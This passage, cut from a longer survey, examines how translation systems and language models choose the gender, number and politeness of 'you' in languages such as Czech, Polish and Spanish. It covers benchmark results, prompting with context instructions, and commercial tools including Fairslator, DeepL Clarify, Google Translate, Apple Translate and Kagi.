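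The regressions for Czech gave much the same results. In Icelandic, systems were again less likely to use the right form when the person addressed was a woman, but the position of the adjective did not consistently reduce accuracy. Two of the three Icelandic systems in the analysis were slightly more likely to use the right form for women if the adjective came first.

### How much a set of templates can show

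Simple patterns make it possible to change one word and see the effect, but real dialogue is more complicated. No passage has more than two people, and in some only one of them speaks. In a scene with three characters, a system would also have to work out which one "you" refers to, and in a long scene the last clue might be a page away. The pattern "I think you're" followed by an adjective also represents little of how people talk.

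Testing only adjectives is less of a limitation for Spanish than for Czech, because adjectives are the main place where a singular "you" shows gender in Spanish. In Czech, past-tense verbs show it too, and a system that handles one well may not handle the other. Whenever a passage establishes a person's gender, that person is a woman or a man, so the accuracy figures don't cover non-binary characters.

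### Neutral translations

When the addressee's gender is unknown, a system can sometimes avoid choosing one. "You're fit" could be *estás en forma* in Spanish, which works for any gender, and Czech *absurdní* ("absurd") is the same for a man and a woman. The first analysis left such translations out, so it couldn't show whether systems used them when they were most needed. *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) reexamined the output of 21 systems and counted the gender-neutral translations.

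Neutral forms were common. When the passage settled the gender, 39 per cent of Spanish translations were neutral on average, and 19 per cent of Czech and Icelandic ones. Most were simply adjectives with one form for both genders. To find out whether systems chose them deliberately, the researchers paired each passage that settled the gender with a nearly identical one that left it open, and calculated

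neutral response = share of neutral translations when open − share when settled

This difference was never more than 3 percentage points in either direction for "I" and "you" in any system or language. The systems used neutral adjectives when these happened to be the natural translation, not because the gender was unknown.

Most of them moved towards the masculine instead. The masculine share rose in 37 of the 46 combinations of system and language. GPT-4's Spanish is a clear case:

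| GPT-4, Spanish | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender settled | 33% | 29% | 38% |
| Gender open | 56% | 6% | 37% |

The exceptions include CUNI-MH in Czech, whose feminine share rose from 43 to 60 per cent. That is a feminine default.

A few systems did produce more neutral translations when the English writer had clearly avoided "he" and "she". In passages where a character says "I think I'm" and the text continues "they said", Claude 3.5's share of neutral Icelandic translations rose from 22 to 40 per cent. It mainly added an optional masculine ending in brackets, *(ur)*, much like a Polish slash form. The researchers counted this as neutral, although it covers only two genders. Five combinations of system and language showed a clear increase, none of them in Spanish.

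Those passages all concern the speaker. But English writers use "you" for the addressee whether they are avoiding a gender or have never thought about it. A system that depends on a sign that the writer wants neutrality will therefore rarely find one in a sentence about "you".

### Newer systems and newer tests

No one appears to have published a rerun of the dialogue test on newer systems. In the 2025 paper, Dawkins and colleagues tried a few examples on Claude 3.7 and ChatGPT, and both used the masculine by default when told only to translate. They tried too few examples to establish how often that happens.

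The nearest large test concerns the writer of a text. In *GENDER1PERSON* (2025), Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski used 1,000 Amazon reviews, each with at least ten uses of "I", and examined translations by 40 systems into Russian and 35 into Serbian. They scored each system by

gender score = 100 × (masculine reviews − feminine reviews) / all reviews

so that 100 means that every reviewer became a man, and −100 that every reviewer became a woman. The overall scores were 33.8 for Russian and 39.0 for Serbian. No system favoured women overall, but seven in each language scored between −10 and 10, which the researchers count as balanced.

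The balance depended on the choice of products. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.7 for Russian, but this average combined 77 for video games with −77 for baby products. The model still assigned gender based on stereotypes about shoppers, much as the 2024 systems did with stereotypes about secretaries and judges, so its translation would usually present a man who reviews a pram as a woman. Only 15 of the 1,000 reviews state the writer's gender outright, so the scores mostly describe what systems do without a clue. The dialogue test is better evidence of whether systems use clues when they have them.

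The best recent evidence on that question is a test by Merx and colleagues, in which Gemma 3 used clues from the preceding sentence, but not reliably. The test covered people mentioned in the text, and the dialogue results suggest that references to addressees would be even harder to translate correctly.

Many more two-person conversations are now available for Arabic, but the researchers supply the genders. El Mekki and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro generate the English side of the Alexandria collection from descriptions of the characters. It consists only of spoken lines, with no "he said" or "she replied". Following the gender labels correctly therefore doesn't show that a model could work out the listener's gender from a story.

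The competition based on that collection does provide evidence about another problem in the dialogue test, which is that one wrong form can lead to the next. El Mekki and colleagues report that one team's system did worse when given its own translations of the earlier lines than when given no earlier lines. Another team translated whole conversations at once and gained about 0.7 chrF++ points over translating turn by turn. In the prompts that Alamr and colleagues wrote for GPT-5.5, the earlier lines appear only in English. This prevents the model from copying a wrong ending from its own Arabic, but it also leaves the model without a record of the forms it has already used. None of these comparisons measured gender separately.

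Rerunning the Spanish, Czech and Icelandic passages would now be more informative than the original run, because WMT (2026) let the designers of such tests specify the prompt for its October 2026 conference. Designers could compare a plain translation request with one that tells the model to work out who is speaking to whom before it chooses any endings.

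## Telling a language model who is being addressed

A user who asks a large language model to translate "Are you blind?" into Polish can add that a woman is shouting it at two men she doesn't know. This specifies her gender and the gender and number of the people she is addressing, and it suggests how polite she is. Unlike a tag, the instruction needs no special training or fixed list of labels, and it doesn't end up in the translation as "She told him:" does. If the user adds nothing, the model relies on patterns it learned in training.

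### What models choose without instructions

To measure these habits, Manna and colleagues made their sentences about people in various jobs neutral by replacing "he" and "she" with "they", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". Three related models then translated the sentences into Italian. Llama 2 is a general model from 2023, TowerBase is Llama 2 further trained on multilingual text and translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase further trained to follow translation instructions.

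| Model | Masculine when the English is neutral | Correct for men | Correct for women | Correct with both "he" and "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.3% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 85.6% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.2% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% |

The last column counts pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun. A pair passes only if the model gets both sentences right, so a model can't pass by always calling mechanics men and nurses women. Instruction tuning tripled this score and more than doubled the accuracy for women, though it somewhat reduced the accuracy for men. The tuned models still did no better than mBART, an older system with a separate encoder and decoder, which passed 38.5 per cent of the pairs.

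Manna and colleagues also measured how much attention each model gave to "she" while it was writing the Italian job title. Most of the increase in attention came with TowerBase, whose translations were no better than Llama 2's. The extra training on translations apparently led the model to attend to the pronoun, but only instruction tuning led it to use the pronoun when translating. As the researchers acknowledge, attention weights don't prove what caused a particular choice.

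All these sentences concern people who are spoken about rather than addressed, so they are only indirect evidence about "you". *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) offers slightly more direct evidence. A linguist marked each person in English sentences from TED talks as male, female or ambiguous, then marked the gendered words in Italian translations by TowerInstruct and mBART. For ambiguous people, TowerInstruct used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times (86 per cent masculine), while mBART used the masculine 221 times and the feminine 29 times (88 per cent).

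The people whose gender is ambiguous include "I" and "you", but the published totals don't count them separately. In one example involving an addressee, TowerInstruct translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice" as *sei ancora asciutta, stai solo facendo il bravo*, where *asciutta* is feminine and *bravo* is masculine. Both words refer to the same person, so the translation is wrong whatever that person's gender.

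When the English made clear that someone was a woman, TowerInstruct used the feminine 104 times and the masculine 8 times. This is far better than its result on the job sentences, perhaps because ordinary sentences often contain more than one clue. The result is also a reason to expect a model to follow a gender the user states.

### Four ways to supply the context

Merx and colleagues tested how well models use such information. Their main test had 504 English sentences from eight kinds of text, including conversations, social media posts and how-to articles. The models translated them into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese under four conditions:

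- The model got the sentence alone, after three fixed sample translations.
- It got five sample translations of similar sentences instead.
- It got the whole paragraph, with the sentence to translate marked.
- It got the sentence with an instruction of one to three sentences about the audience, tone and purpose. Google's Gemini 3 Flash drafted these instructions from notes on each sentence, and a person revised them.

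Gemini 3 Flash also judged the results, scoring each translation from 0 to 100 for meaning and, separately, for "adaptedness", or how well the translation suited the purpose in the instruction. The judge was always given the instruction, without any indication of whether the translating model had received it. To check the judge, one native speaker of each language scored 160 translations. The judge's adaptedness scores correlated with the human scores at 0.82 in French but only 0.54 in Khmer and 0.57 in Ukrainian.

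One sentence, "I am glad that you agree", came with an instruction to make it a casual, sarcastic message between female friends. Without the instruction, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 wrote *Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord*, using the formal *vous* and leaving the speaker's gender open with a bracketed *e*. With the instruction, the model wrote *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement*.

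The second version is right for two friends, but it doesn't show whether "female" affected the translation, because *d'accord* has the same form for everyone and *super* replaces the one word that would have shown the speaker's gender. Hebrew would be a better test, since "you agree" is *ata maskim* to a man and *at maskima* to a woman.

Average adaptedness across the five languages was:

| Model | Sentence alone | Similar examples | Paragraph | Instruction |
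|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 63.9 | 66.1 | 63.1 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 74.2 | 77.1 | 71.8 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 82.6 | 83.8 | 80.3 | 91.7 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 87.2 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 97.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | not tested | 88.2 | 95.7 |

The instruction helped much more than the paragraph for every model except the smallest. The paragraph lowered the scores of the Gemma 3 models. The gains were largest in conversation (16.5 points for the 27-billion-parameter model), where "you" most often means one particular person, and smallest in how-to texts (2.5 points).

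A second test, with the same 27-billion model and more than 50 languages, gave an average gain of 16.9 points. Arabic and Japanese gained 20 to 28 points, compared with 13 to 16 for French, Italian and Dutch. Merx and colleagues attribute the larger gains to grammar that marks more social distinctions, and they give Arabic forms of address as an example. The scores don't show how much of the Arabic gain came from gender, because the instructions for this test mainly described the setting, audience and tone.

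### Facts or commands

An instruction can describe the situation ("this is a conversation between two female friends") or prescribe the style ("use casual language"). Merx and colleagues tested each part separately. In Indonesian, the description alone gave 86 per cent of the benefit of the full instruction. In Javanese it gave only 42 per cent, while the style instruction alone gave 79 per cent. The model seems to infer how friends talk from the description in Indonesian, but to need explicit instructions about style in Javanese. For a language with little training data, a user might therefore get better results by asking for "feminine singular forms of *you*" than by mentioning that the reader is a woman, although nobody has tested this for gender.

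Descriptions also worked well for politeness in better-resourced languages. In a test covering eight of them, the 27-billion-parameter model was told to be formal or informal and used the requested level in 95.0 per cent of the translations that showed a politeness level. When given only a description of the scene, it scored 93.1 per cent.

The second figure depends on a revised set of scenes. The researchers first used a public forum where two strangers meet as a formal setting, but the model's translations were formal 89.8 per cent of the time in Hindi and 7.4 per cent in German. They thought the model had learned local custom, since Germans do address strangers online informally, so they replaced the forum with a professional conference.

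In Polish, a user who describes only the tone can make a gender error more likely. "Translate this as a letter to a new client" calls for formal address, so the model has to choose between *pan* (for a man) and *pani* (for a woman) when the prompt doesn't give the client's gender.

### What else an instruction changes

When given the instruction, the model changed *vous* to *tu* in the French message between friends, but it also added "ah" and "finally", neither of which is in the English. Vincent and colleagues counted such rewording as a fault in their Polish systems. By that standard, a free-text instruction is imprecise because it can change more than the form of address.

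In tests by Merx and colleagues, instructions lowered the chrF++ scores of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 by 3.7 to 11.1 points, depending on the language, because the translations moved away from rather formal references. When the judge was given the source but not the instruction, it rated the instructed translations 2.3 points lower for meaning in French and 3.4 lower in Khmer. It had rated them higher when it was also given the instruction. Some of these changes are what the user asked for, but someone translating a contract or a film script may not want them.

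A narrower request should reduce the problem. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) describes a prompt that has GPT-4 make the speaker of an Italian translation female by changing as few words as possible. It tells GPT-4 to keep the words that show other people's gender, and to change nothing if the speaker is a group or their gender can't be determined. A version for the addressee would only need to swap the roles. It would perform the same task as the Arabic rewriting system without needing that system's corpus, word table and neural networks, but it would have to be tested separately because GPT-4 could still confuse "I" with "you".

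### When the instruction is too much for the model

The smallest Gemma 3 model often failed to translate into the right language when given an instruction. The share of outputs that were in the wrong language or weren't translations at all rose from 7.0 to 45.5 per cent in Javanese and from 2.6 to 16.5 per cent in Ukrainian. Many of the failed Javanese outputs were in Indonesian. The model also sometimes answered a question instead of translating it. For example, it might respond to "Are you blind?" by saying that it is a computer program.

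Merx and colleagues largely fixed this by training a small add-on to the model with translations from a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family. Failures fell to 4.0 per cent in Javanese and to none in Ukrainian. An add-on trained only on Ukrainian reduced the Javanese failures to 7.6 per cent, so the small model had mainly lacked the general skill of following an instruction while translating. This matters for translation on a phone, where only a small model may fit.

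### The gender test and its scoring

To test gender directly, Merx and colleagues used MT-GenEval, a set of sentences that Currey and colleagues published in 2022. In the part where the only clue to a person's gender is in the preceding sentence, the 27-billion Gemma 3 scored 47.0 per cent with the sentence alone. The other conditions gave:

| Context | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Spanish | Average of eight languages |
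|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 66.6% | 56.8% | 60.2% | 76.6% | 67.5% |
| Instruction stating the gender | 72.2% | 65.0% | 64.8% | 81.9% | 72.9% |
| Instruction written by the model | 58.7% | 53.3% | 53.1% | 70.6% | 60.7% |

In all eight languages, stating the gender worked better than supplying the paragraph. The scores were still low for a model that had been told the gender, partly because of how the translations were scored. They were especially low in Hindi and Russian, where about a third of the translations failed.

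MT-GenEval's official measure counts a translation as correct if it contains no word of the wrong gender, so an empty output scores 100 per cent. Merx and colleagues found that copying the English sentence unchanged scores between 90.7 and 100 per cent, depending on the language. They therefore used a stricter measure that also requires at least one word of the right gender.

The stricter measure is also flawed, because it counts correct translations that avoid gender as errors. Suppose 100 translations address a woman, and 60 use a feminine form, 10 a masculine form and 30 neither. The official measure gives 90 per cent and the strict one 60. The agreement score, which leaves out the 30, gives 60 / 70, or about 86 per cent. The strict score is too low if the 30 are sentences like the Polish *Rozumiesz?* ("Do you understand?"), and the official score is far too high if they are empty.

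The benefit of instructions doesn't depend on this choice. In another part of MT-GenEval, where the sentence itself contains the clue to gender, repeating the gender in an instruction raised the official score from 72.8 to 79.3 per cent and the strict score by a similar amount. These sentences are about people mentioned in the text. A test of "you" would also have to check that the model applied the stated gender to the right person.

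### Instructions that the model writes itself

Few users will write a brief for every sentence, so Merx and colleagues had the model write its own brief on the setting, audience and tone, based on the surrounding paragraph. For adaptedness, these briefs gave 71 per cent of the benefit of the human-edited instructions with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 80 per cent with Gemma 4. The researchers found that, in its reasoning, Gemma 4 tended to draft a translation at once and then revise single words. Writing a brief first makes it identify the audience before it starts translating.

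The brief did worse on gender than the paragraph it replaced, as the table shows, perhaps because any fact the brief leaves out is lost. Adding questions to the prompt about who is speaking to whom and everyone's gender might prevent this. Passing the paragraph along with the brief would be a further safeguard.

If the text doesn't reveal a person's gender, a model asked to state it may invent one. *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (2025) describes asking GPT-4o for short biographies of the people in a dialogue, so that the model could recreate the dialogue in other languages. GPT-4o had to infer or assign each speaker's gender, and it made every pair a man and a woman. After the researchers changed the prompt to encourage variety, 88 per cent of the pairs were still a man and a woman, 6 per cent were two men, 2 per cent were two women, and 4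 per cent were a non-binary person and a woman. If the model had picked men and women at random with equal probability, about half of the pairs would have been mixed.

Some of the systems that Dawkins and colleagues tested on written conversations made the same assumption. A brief makes this assumption more dangerous because it records the guess as a fact. The model then translates "Are you blind?" with the feminine *ślepa*, and nobody reading the brief can tell whether "she" came from the script or from GPT-4o.

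The brief should therefore allow "unknown" as an answer. A second check could compare the brief with the source and remove any gender that the source doesn't support. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* includes a prompt for a similar procedure, in which a model rewrites a conversation after a verifier has found gender mistakes or assumptions in it.

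### Can a model tell when it is guessing?

A good system would be unsure about gender when the source leaves it open. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, argue that it should then ask for clarification or offer several translations. They measured uncertainty by drawing 128 random translations of each sentence from a system and seeing how much these varied. One of their measures, gender entropy, looks only at the gender of a particular noun:

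*H* = −Σ *p*(*g*) · log *p*(*g*)

where *p*(*g*) is the share of the translations with gender *g*. With natural logarithms, 64 masculine and 64 feminine translations give the maximum of 0.69. If all 128 are masculine, the result is 0. Their main measure compares the meaning of whole translations instead, which also picks up differences in gendered verbs.

They applied it to two older translation systems, OPUS-MT and M2M100, not to large language models. For Spanish and French, both systems varied less when the English had "they" than when it had "he" or "she", even though "they" leaves the gender unspecified. For Ukrainian and Russian, both varied more with "they", as they should. Yet the Spanish and French translations were of higher quality, so a system that translates better isn't necessarily better at recognising when gender is ambiguous.

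One sentence was about a mechanic who called to say that a repair was complete. When the sentence referred to the mechanic as "they", OPUS-MT always translated "mechanic" as masculine in all four languages. With "she", 43 of the 128 Spanish translations and 72 of the Ukrainian ones were feminine. After the researchers applied a debiasing method that removes the association between job titles and gender, every Ukrainian translation was feminine, with both "she" and "they". An ordinary accuracy test would detect only the improvement for "she", but the uniformly feminine translations for "they" show that the system had replaced a masculine default with a feminine one.

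Such measures are useful for studying a system, but they would be a poor way to decide when to ask the user a question. A system with a strong masculine default produces the masculine every time, so its entropy is 0 and the question would never appear, even though this is where the user most needs it. It would be safer to base the decision on grammar and ask when the translation marks the addressee's gender but nothing in the source or the instructions settles it.

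### Training a model to include everyone

Wróblewska and Żuk tried to make instructions about gender unnecessary by training Polish and multilingual models on inclusive language. Their data, all written by people, consist of about 31,500 proofreading examples, in which ordinary Polish text is made inclusive, and about 2,500 examples of translation between Polish and English.

Training improved proofreading far more than written guidelines did. The researchers measured performance with F1, which weights precision and recall equally, on a scale from 0 to 100. Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, scored 0.4 without training. A long set of guidelines raised its score to 2.9, while training raised it to 59.9.

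The result was the reverse for translation from English into Polish. With the guidelines and a few sample translations, the untrained model reached a BLEU score of 43.2, while the trained one never got above 35.0. Wróblewska and Żuk suspect that the training data had too few translation examples and that training on them damaged some of the model's existing skill. BLEU measures general quality as well as inclusive forms, so the gap doesn't show which version handled gender better.

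Even successful training of this kind would solve only part of the problem with "you". It could teach a model to write both endings, or to rephrase, when a message goes to unknown readers. But a letter to Anna needs only feminine forms, and the model has to get her gender from the letter or the user.

### Chatbots and their own users

The most advanced models have had little public testing on this point. Merx and colleagues included GPT-5.4 only in their tests of tone and meaning. The closest evidence comes from El Mekki and colleagues' Arabic test, in which Gemini 3 Flash nearly always used the right forms when told both people's genders. This suggests a strong model follows a stated gender well, but it doesn't show what the model does when no gender is stated.

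There also seems to be little published research on how chatbots address their own users in Polish, Hebrew or Arabic. According to Ynetnews' *Artificial intelligence inherits human bias, reinforcing gender stereotypes*, Hebrew forces a choice of gender in almost every sentence. Perlmutter, interviewed in the article, suggests that users ask the chatbot to take gender into account and to store this in its memory, but adds that not everyone is aware of the issue.

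Users often reveal their gender through the grammar of their own messages. A Pole who writes *zrobiłam* ("I did") has used a feminine verb, so a chatbot can reply with the feminine *zrobiłaś* ("you did"). The verb in the Hebrew *ani rotsa* ("I want") is also feminine. Arabic verbs don't mark the gender of "I", so a chatbot would have to ask or wait until the user describes themselves with a gendered adjective.

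A stored gender can also cause errors if the chatbot applies it to the wrong person. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot that has stored only her gender to translate an email to her brother into Hebrew. Her gender should determine the forms for "I", but the chatbot might also use it for "you", which should be masculine.

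## Asking the user: Fairslator and commercial translators

When neither the text nor the user's instructions show who "you" is, a translation system can ask. "You are happy" has six possible Czech translations:

| Addressee | Familiar | Polite |
|---|---|---|
| One man | *Ty jseš šťastný* | *Vy jste šťastný* |
| One woman | *Ty jseš šťastná* | *Vy jste šťastná* |
| Several men or a mixed group | *Vy jste šťastní* | *Vy jste šťastní* |
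| Several women | *Vy jste šťastné* | *Vy jste šťastné* |

In *We need to talk about bias in machine translation*, the computational linguist Měchura (2022) uses this example to argue that the user should choose between the translations, because only the user knows which one is right. Měchura built Fairslator, an experimental website that lets people do so.

### A classification of what English leaves out

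To ask a sensible question, the software has to identify what information is missing and whom it concerns. In *A taxonomy of bias-causing ambiguities in machine translation*, Měchura (2022) distinguishes the speaker, the listener and "bystanders" (anyone else the text mentions). The missing information about the listener can be their gender, how many people are being addressed, or how politely the speaker is addressing them. For the speaker and bystanders, the taxonomy covers only gender, since English already distinguishes "I" from "we" and "doctor" from "doctors".

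In one of Měchura's examples, "I would like to ask whether this is your new doctor" is translated into Czech as *Chtěla bych se zeptat, jestli tohle je tvůj nový lékař*. In the Czech, the speaker is a woman (*chtěla*), the listener is one person on familiar terms with the speaker (*tvůj*) and the doctor is a man (*lékař*), but the English specifies none of this. The Czech doesn't show the listener's gender, so there is no reason to ask the user about it.

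Fairslator records each ambiguity in a short code. For "Are you the new director?" in German, the code could be

2. tsm | tsf | vsm | vsf : tsm

The 2 stands for the listener. In the rest of the code, *t* is familiar and *v* polite (from the Latin pronouns *tu* and *vos*), *s* is singular, and *m* and *f* are masculine and feminine. The four readings before the colon are the ones the English allows, and the one after it is the one used in the translation. The translation here is *Bist du der neue Direktor?*, said to a man on familiar terms. For a woman, *der neue Direktor* becomes *die neue Direktorin*, and polite address changes *Bist du* to *Sind Sie*.

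The English wording can rule out some readings. In "Did you do it yourself?", the word "yourself" shows that the question addresses one person. The German translation doesn't show gender, so the code has just two readings, familiar and polite. Měchura gives five such patterns for the listener in German. Only two involve gender, and both need a noun such as "director" or "teachers". In Czech, an adjective or a past-tense verb is enough to show gender.

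Měchura defines bias as a tendency to make some unjustified assumptions more often than others. By this definition, a system that always addresses people as women is as biased as one that always addresses them as men, and a system that picks at random isn't biased at all. The random system would still be wrong for about half its users, so removing bias in this sense doesn't make the translations correct.

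The classification assumes that "you" refers to the same person throughout a text. In Měchura's own counterexample, "How are you? Very well, and you?", it treats the two people as one, so it can't handle the two-person conversations that Dawkins and colleagues wrote, or most film scenes. It also has no code for gender-neutral forms, which Měchura lists as a gap to fill.

### Why ask at all?

Měchura argues that better AI can make better use of clues but can't supply missing ones. Without clues, a system that follows the majority in its training data will be wrong for some users, however good the model is. Users who can't read the target language most need a correct translation, but they won't notice the mistake and so can't correct it.

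Sometimes the source text does contain the information missing from the translation. Měchura found in 2022 that Google Translate turned the polite German question *Was haben Sie getan?* ("What have you done?") into the familiar Czech *Co jsi udělal?*, probably because it translated through English, where "you" doesn't mark politeness. The Czech verb also has a masculine ending, although the German doesn't specify the addressee's gender. Here the system should keep the politeness from the German and ask the user only about gender.

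The argument is sound for a single sentence with no context, where the answer has to come from outside the text. But the user isn't the only possible source. A television company's records or a customer database may list the addressee. Some ambiguities also don't need to be resolved. The Polish *Rozumiesz?* ("Do you understand?") suits a friend of any gender, so a system can use it without finding out more. Asking makes most sense when the system has already checked the surrounding text and any records, and neutral wording would be awkward.

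### Fairslator on one sentence

Fairslator does not translate. It corrects the output of DeepL, Google Translate or Microsoft Translator, whichever the user selects. For "You are happy" in Czech, the process has four steps:

1. Fairslator sends the English to the chosen service. Suppose the service returns *Ty jseš šťastný*, for one man on familiar terms.
2. A parser called UDPipe 2, from Charles University in Prague, analyses the grammar of both sentences. Fairslator's own rules then compare them. The pronoun *ty* and the verb *jseš* show one familiar addressee, the adjective *šťastný* shows a man, and nothing in the English supports any of these choices.
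3. The website shows the translation with a menu headed "Who are you saying it to?" The options use everyday words such as "a man", "a woman" and "several people", and avoid terms like "masculine" and "plural".
4. If the user chooses one woman, addressed politely, Fairslator changes all three words. *Ty* becomes *Vy*, *jseš* becomes *jste* and *šťastný* becomes *šťastná*.

The last step is harder than it looks because polite Czech makes the verb plural but keeps the adjective singular. A rule that made the whole sentence plural would produce *Vy jste šťastné*, which addresses a group of women.

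One word can also depend on two people. In the sentence about the doctor, *tvůj* ("your") is informal because of how the speaker addresses the listener, but its ending agrees with "doctor". If the user makes the address polite and the doctor a woman, Fairslator changes *tvůj* to *váš* and then *váš* to *vaše*. The feminine ending reflects the doctor's gender, so using it to infer the listener's gender would be a mistake.

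Měchura wrote the rules by hand and estimates that one language pair takes one person fewer than ten days. At nine days each, 20 pairs would take 180 working days, which a large company could afford. But the programmer has to know the grammar of both languages well, and the estimate comes from a first version. A Polish version might take longer, because Vincent and colleagues' rules needed a long list of nouns to ignore.

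Měchura says Fairslator's accuracy is high but that "precisely how high is not known yet", because there had been no systematic tests. Most of the remaining errors come from the parser and can't be fixed by changing the rules.

According to its own timeline, Fairslator launched in February 2022 with translation from English into German and Czech, then added Irish in April and French in August. Of these four languages, only Czech has verbs that regularly show the addressee's gender. Irish distinguishes singular from plural "you" but doesn't mark gender or politeness.

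A version for software developers followed in 2023. Fairslator offers it for German and French only, and suggests it for subtitles, live chat and personalised apps, where the developer may already know who is speaking to whom. It can turn the polite German *Wissen Sie, wo Sie sind?* ("Do you know where you are?") into the familiar *Weißt du, wo du bist?* for one person or *Wisst ihr, wo ihr seid?* for several.

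None of these versions covers Polish, Hebrew or Arabic. The design should suit Arabic better than one might expect, because Fairslator reads both the English and the translation, unlike the Arabic rewriting system of Alhafni and colleagues.

### DeepL: questions about ambiguous words

The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025) reported the launch of Clarify in March 2025. Clarify looks for ambiguities in a text and asks the user about them. An American who writes "03/04/2025" probably means 4 March, but a German reader would take it as 3 April, so Clarify asks which date the writer means. The launch announcement, DeepL's *Context matters! Introducing Clarify, your on-demand translation expert*, also gives the example of "lawyer", for which the user can choose a male lawyer, a female lawyer or a German term that doesn't show gender.

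DeepL's *How we made Clarify* describes the tool's training data. Language experts collected questions worth asking, many of them about gender, formality or words with several meanings. The gender examples are the nouns "doctor" and "lawyer", and DeepL doesn't say whether Clarify also asks about the gender of "you".

In German this makes little difference, because the addressee's gender shows mainly in nouns. It would matter much more in Polish, but in May 2026 the product page for DeepL's *Clarify* feature still listed only English and German. According to the launch announcement, only paying subscribers could use the feature.

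Developers who use DeepL's programming interface can also send up to ten custom instructions with each request, each up to 300 characters long, according to DeepL's *Learn how to create effective custom instructions to customize your translation behavior*. An instruction such as "Address the reader as one woman" would fit the format. DeepL recommends using instructions that apply to single sentences and writing them in English or the target language.

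DeepL's gender example concerns job titles, so a developer would have to test whether an instruction about the reader's gender works. DeepL also warns that a broad instruction can override a specific one, so a company that asks for "elegant, luxurious language" and feminine forms might get only the elegant language. Asking for feminine forms helps only if the company already knows that the reader is a woman.

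### Google: two versions, and a button for questions

Google Translate used to give one translation for a word with masculine and feminine forms, typically the masculine for "doctor" and the feminine for "nurse". In December 2018 it began to show both forms for some languages, as Price (2018) reported in *Google Translate Now Offers Gender-Specific Translations in Some Languages*. Google now offers both versions of single words in several languages, and of short phrases and sentences in fewer languages. Its help page doesn't list the languages or specify whether sentences about "you" get both versions.

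When Měchura tested the feature in 2022, nouns such as "teacher" triggered it in English-to-Spanish translation, but adjectives and participles did not. Měchura also thought the labels "feminine" and "masculine" were unclear. In "How do you like your new teacher?", a user who doesn't know the target language can't tell whether "feminine" refers to the teacher, to "you" or to the speaker. Fairslator's question, "Who is the teacher?", avoids this problem.

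Two versions are also too few for many sentences. "You are happy" would need six in Czech. Because a list of six would be confusing, Fairslator shows one translation and lets the user adjust it.

In February 2026, Google added alternative translations with advice on when to use each, plus an "understand" button for an explanation and an "ask" button for further questions. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (Sheets, 2026) presents these features as help with idioms, tone and regional differences. They were first available in the mobile app in the United States and India. The announcement contains nothing about gender or the addressee.

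A user could press "ask" and type "How would I say this to a woman?" That would be useful, but the user has to raise the question, whereas Fairslator prompts the user about it. Someone who doesn't know that Polish verbs show the listener's gender has no reason to ask about it.

### Apple: a choice for each person

Since iOS 17, Apple's Translate app has let users choose the gender of people in translations from English into Spanish, French and Portuguese. Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* explains that users can choose separately for each person. This improves on showing only an all-masculine and an all-feminine version, because the people in a sentence can differ in gender. "The secretary was angry with the boss" has four Spanish translations, and a sentence with *n* people of unspecified gender has 2ⁿ.

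Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, avoid producing all of these separately. Their system writes one translation with pairs of alternatives in it:

(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

It also links each pair to an English word. The first two pairs are linked to "secretary" and the third to "boss", so choosing a female secretary changes both *el secretario* and *enojado* without changing the boss's gender.

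The system learns these links through its attention weights, which measure how much it relies on each English word at each point in the translation. During training, the developers minimise

*L* = *L*(translation) − (λ / *k*) Σ log P(*mᵢ*, *aᵢ*)

Here *L*(translation) is the ordinary training error, *k* is the number of pairs, and λ sets the weight of the links. *P*(*mᵢ*, *aᵢ*) is the system's attention to the correct English word *aᵢ* at *mᵢ*, a marker between the two forms of pair *i*. The second term shrinks as that attention rises. The app therefore gets the alternatives and the links from a single translation, with no extra waiting time.

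The same design could handle the gender of the person addressed. "Are you tired?" would become *¿Estás (cansado / cansada)?*, with both forms linked to "you". But Apple's examples are nouns such as "nurse", "secretary" and "boss", and neither Apple's article nor the research paper makes clear whether the design also covers "you". Much of the training text came from Wikipedia, which rarely addresses its readers.

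Garg and colleagues also require the alternatives to differ only in gender, not in formality. A user could therefore switch between the Polish *pan* and *pani*, but not from *pan* to the familiar *ty*. The researchers released training data for five languages. Russian is the only Slavic one, and Polish, Hebrew and Arabic are not included.

### Kagi: a setting for the addressee

Kagi, best known for its search engine, has a translator with separate settings for the speaker's gender and the addressee's. In a reply on its feedback forum, Kagi gave an example web address that sets both, along with the level of formality and a description of the context. The same fields appear in *go-kagi-translate* (2026), an unofficial program by the developer xnacly for using the translator.

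Among the commercial products compared here, only Kagi Translate clearly lets a user specify the gender of "you". A woman writing to a male friend can set "female" for herself and "male" for him, and the settings don't depend on whether the sentence contains a noun like "doctor". Kagi advertises more than 100 languages but doesn't specify which of them the gender settings affect. There seem to be no published tests of how reliably the settings work in Polish, Hebrew or Arabic.

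The settings apply to the whole text, so they suit a letter better than a dialogue. Users also have to think of the problem themselves, because Kagi doesn't prompt them.

| Product | How the user chooses | Covers the gender of "you"? | Polish, Hebrew or Arabic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairslator website | Answers a question about the translation | Yes | No |
| DeepL Clarify | Answers a question about the text | Unclear, examples are nouns | No |
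| Google's gender-specific translations | Picks one of two versions | Unclear | Languages not named |
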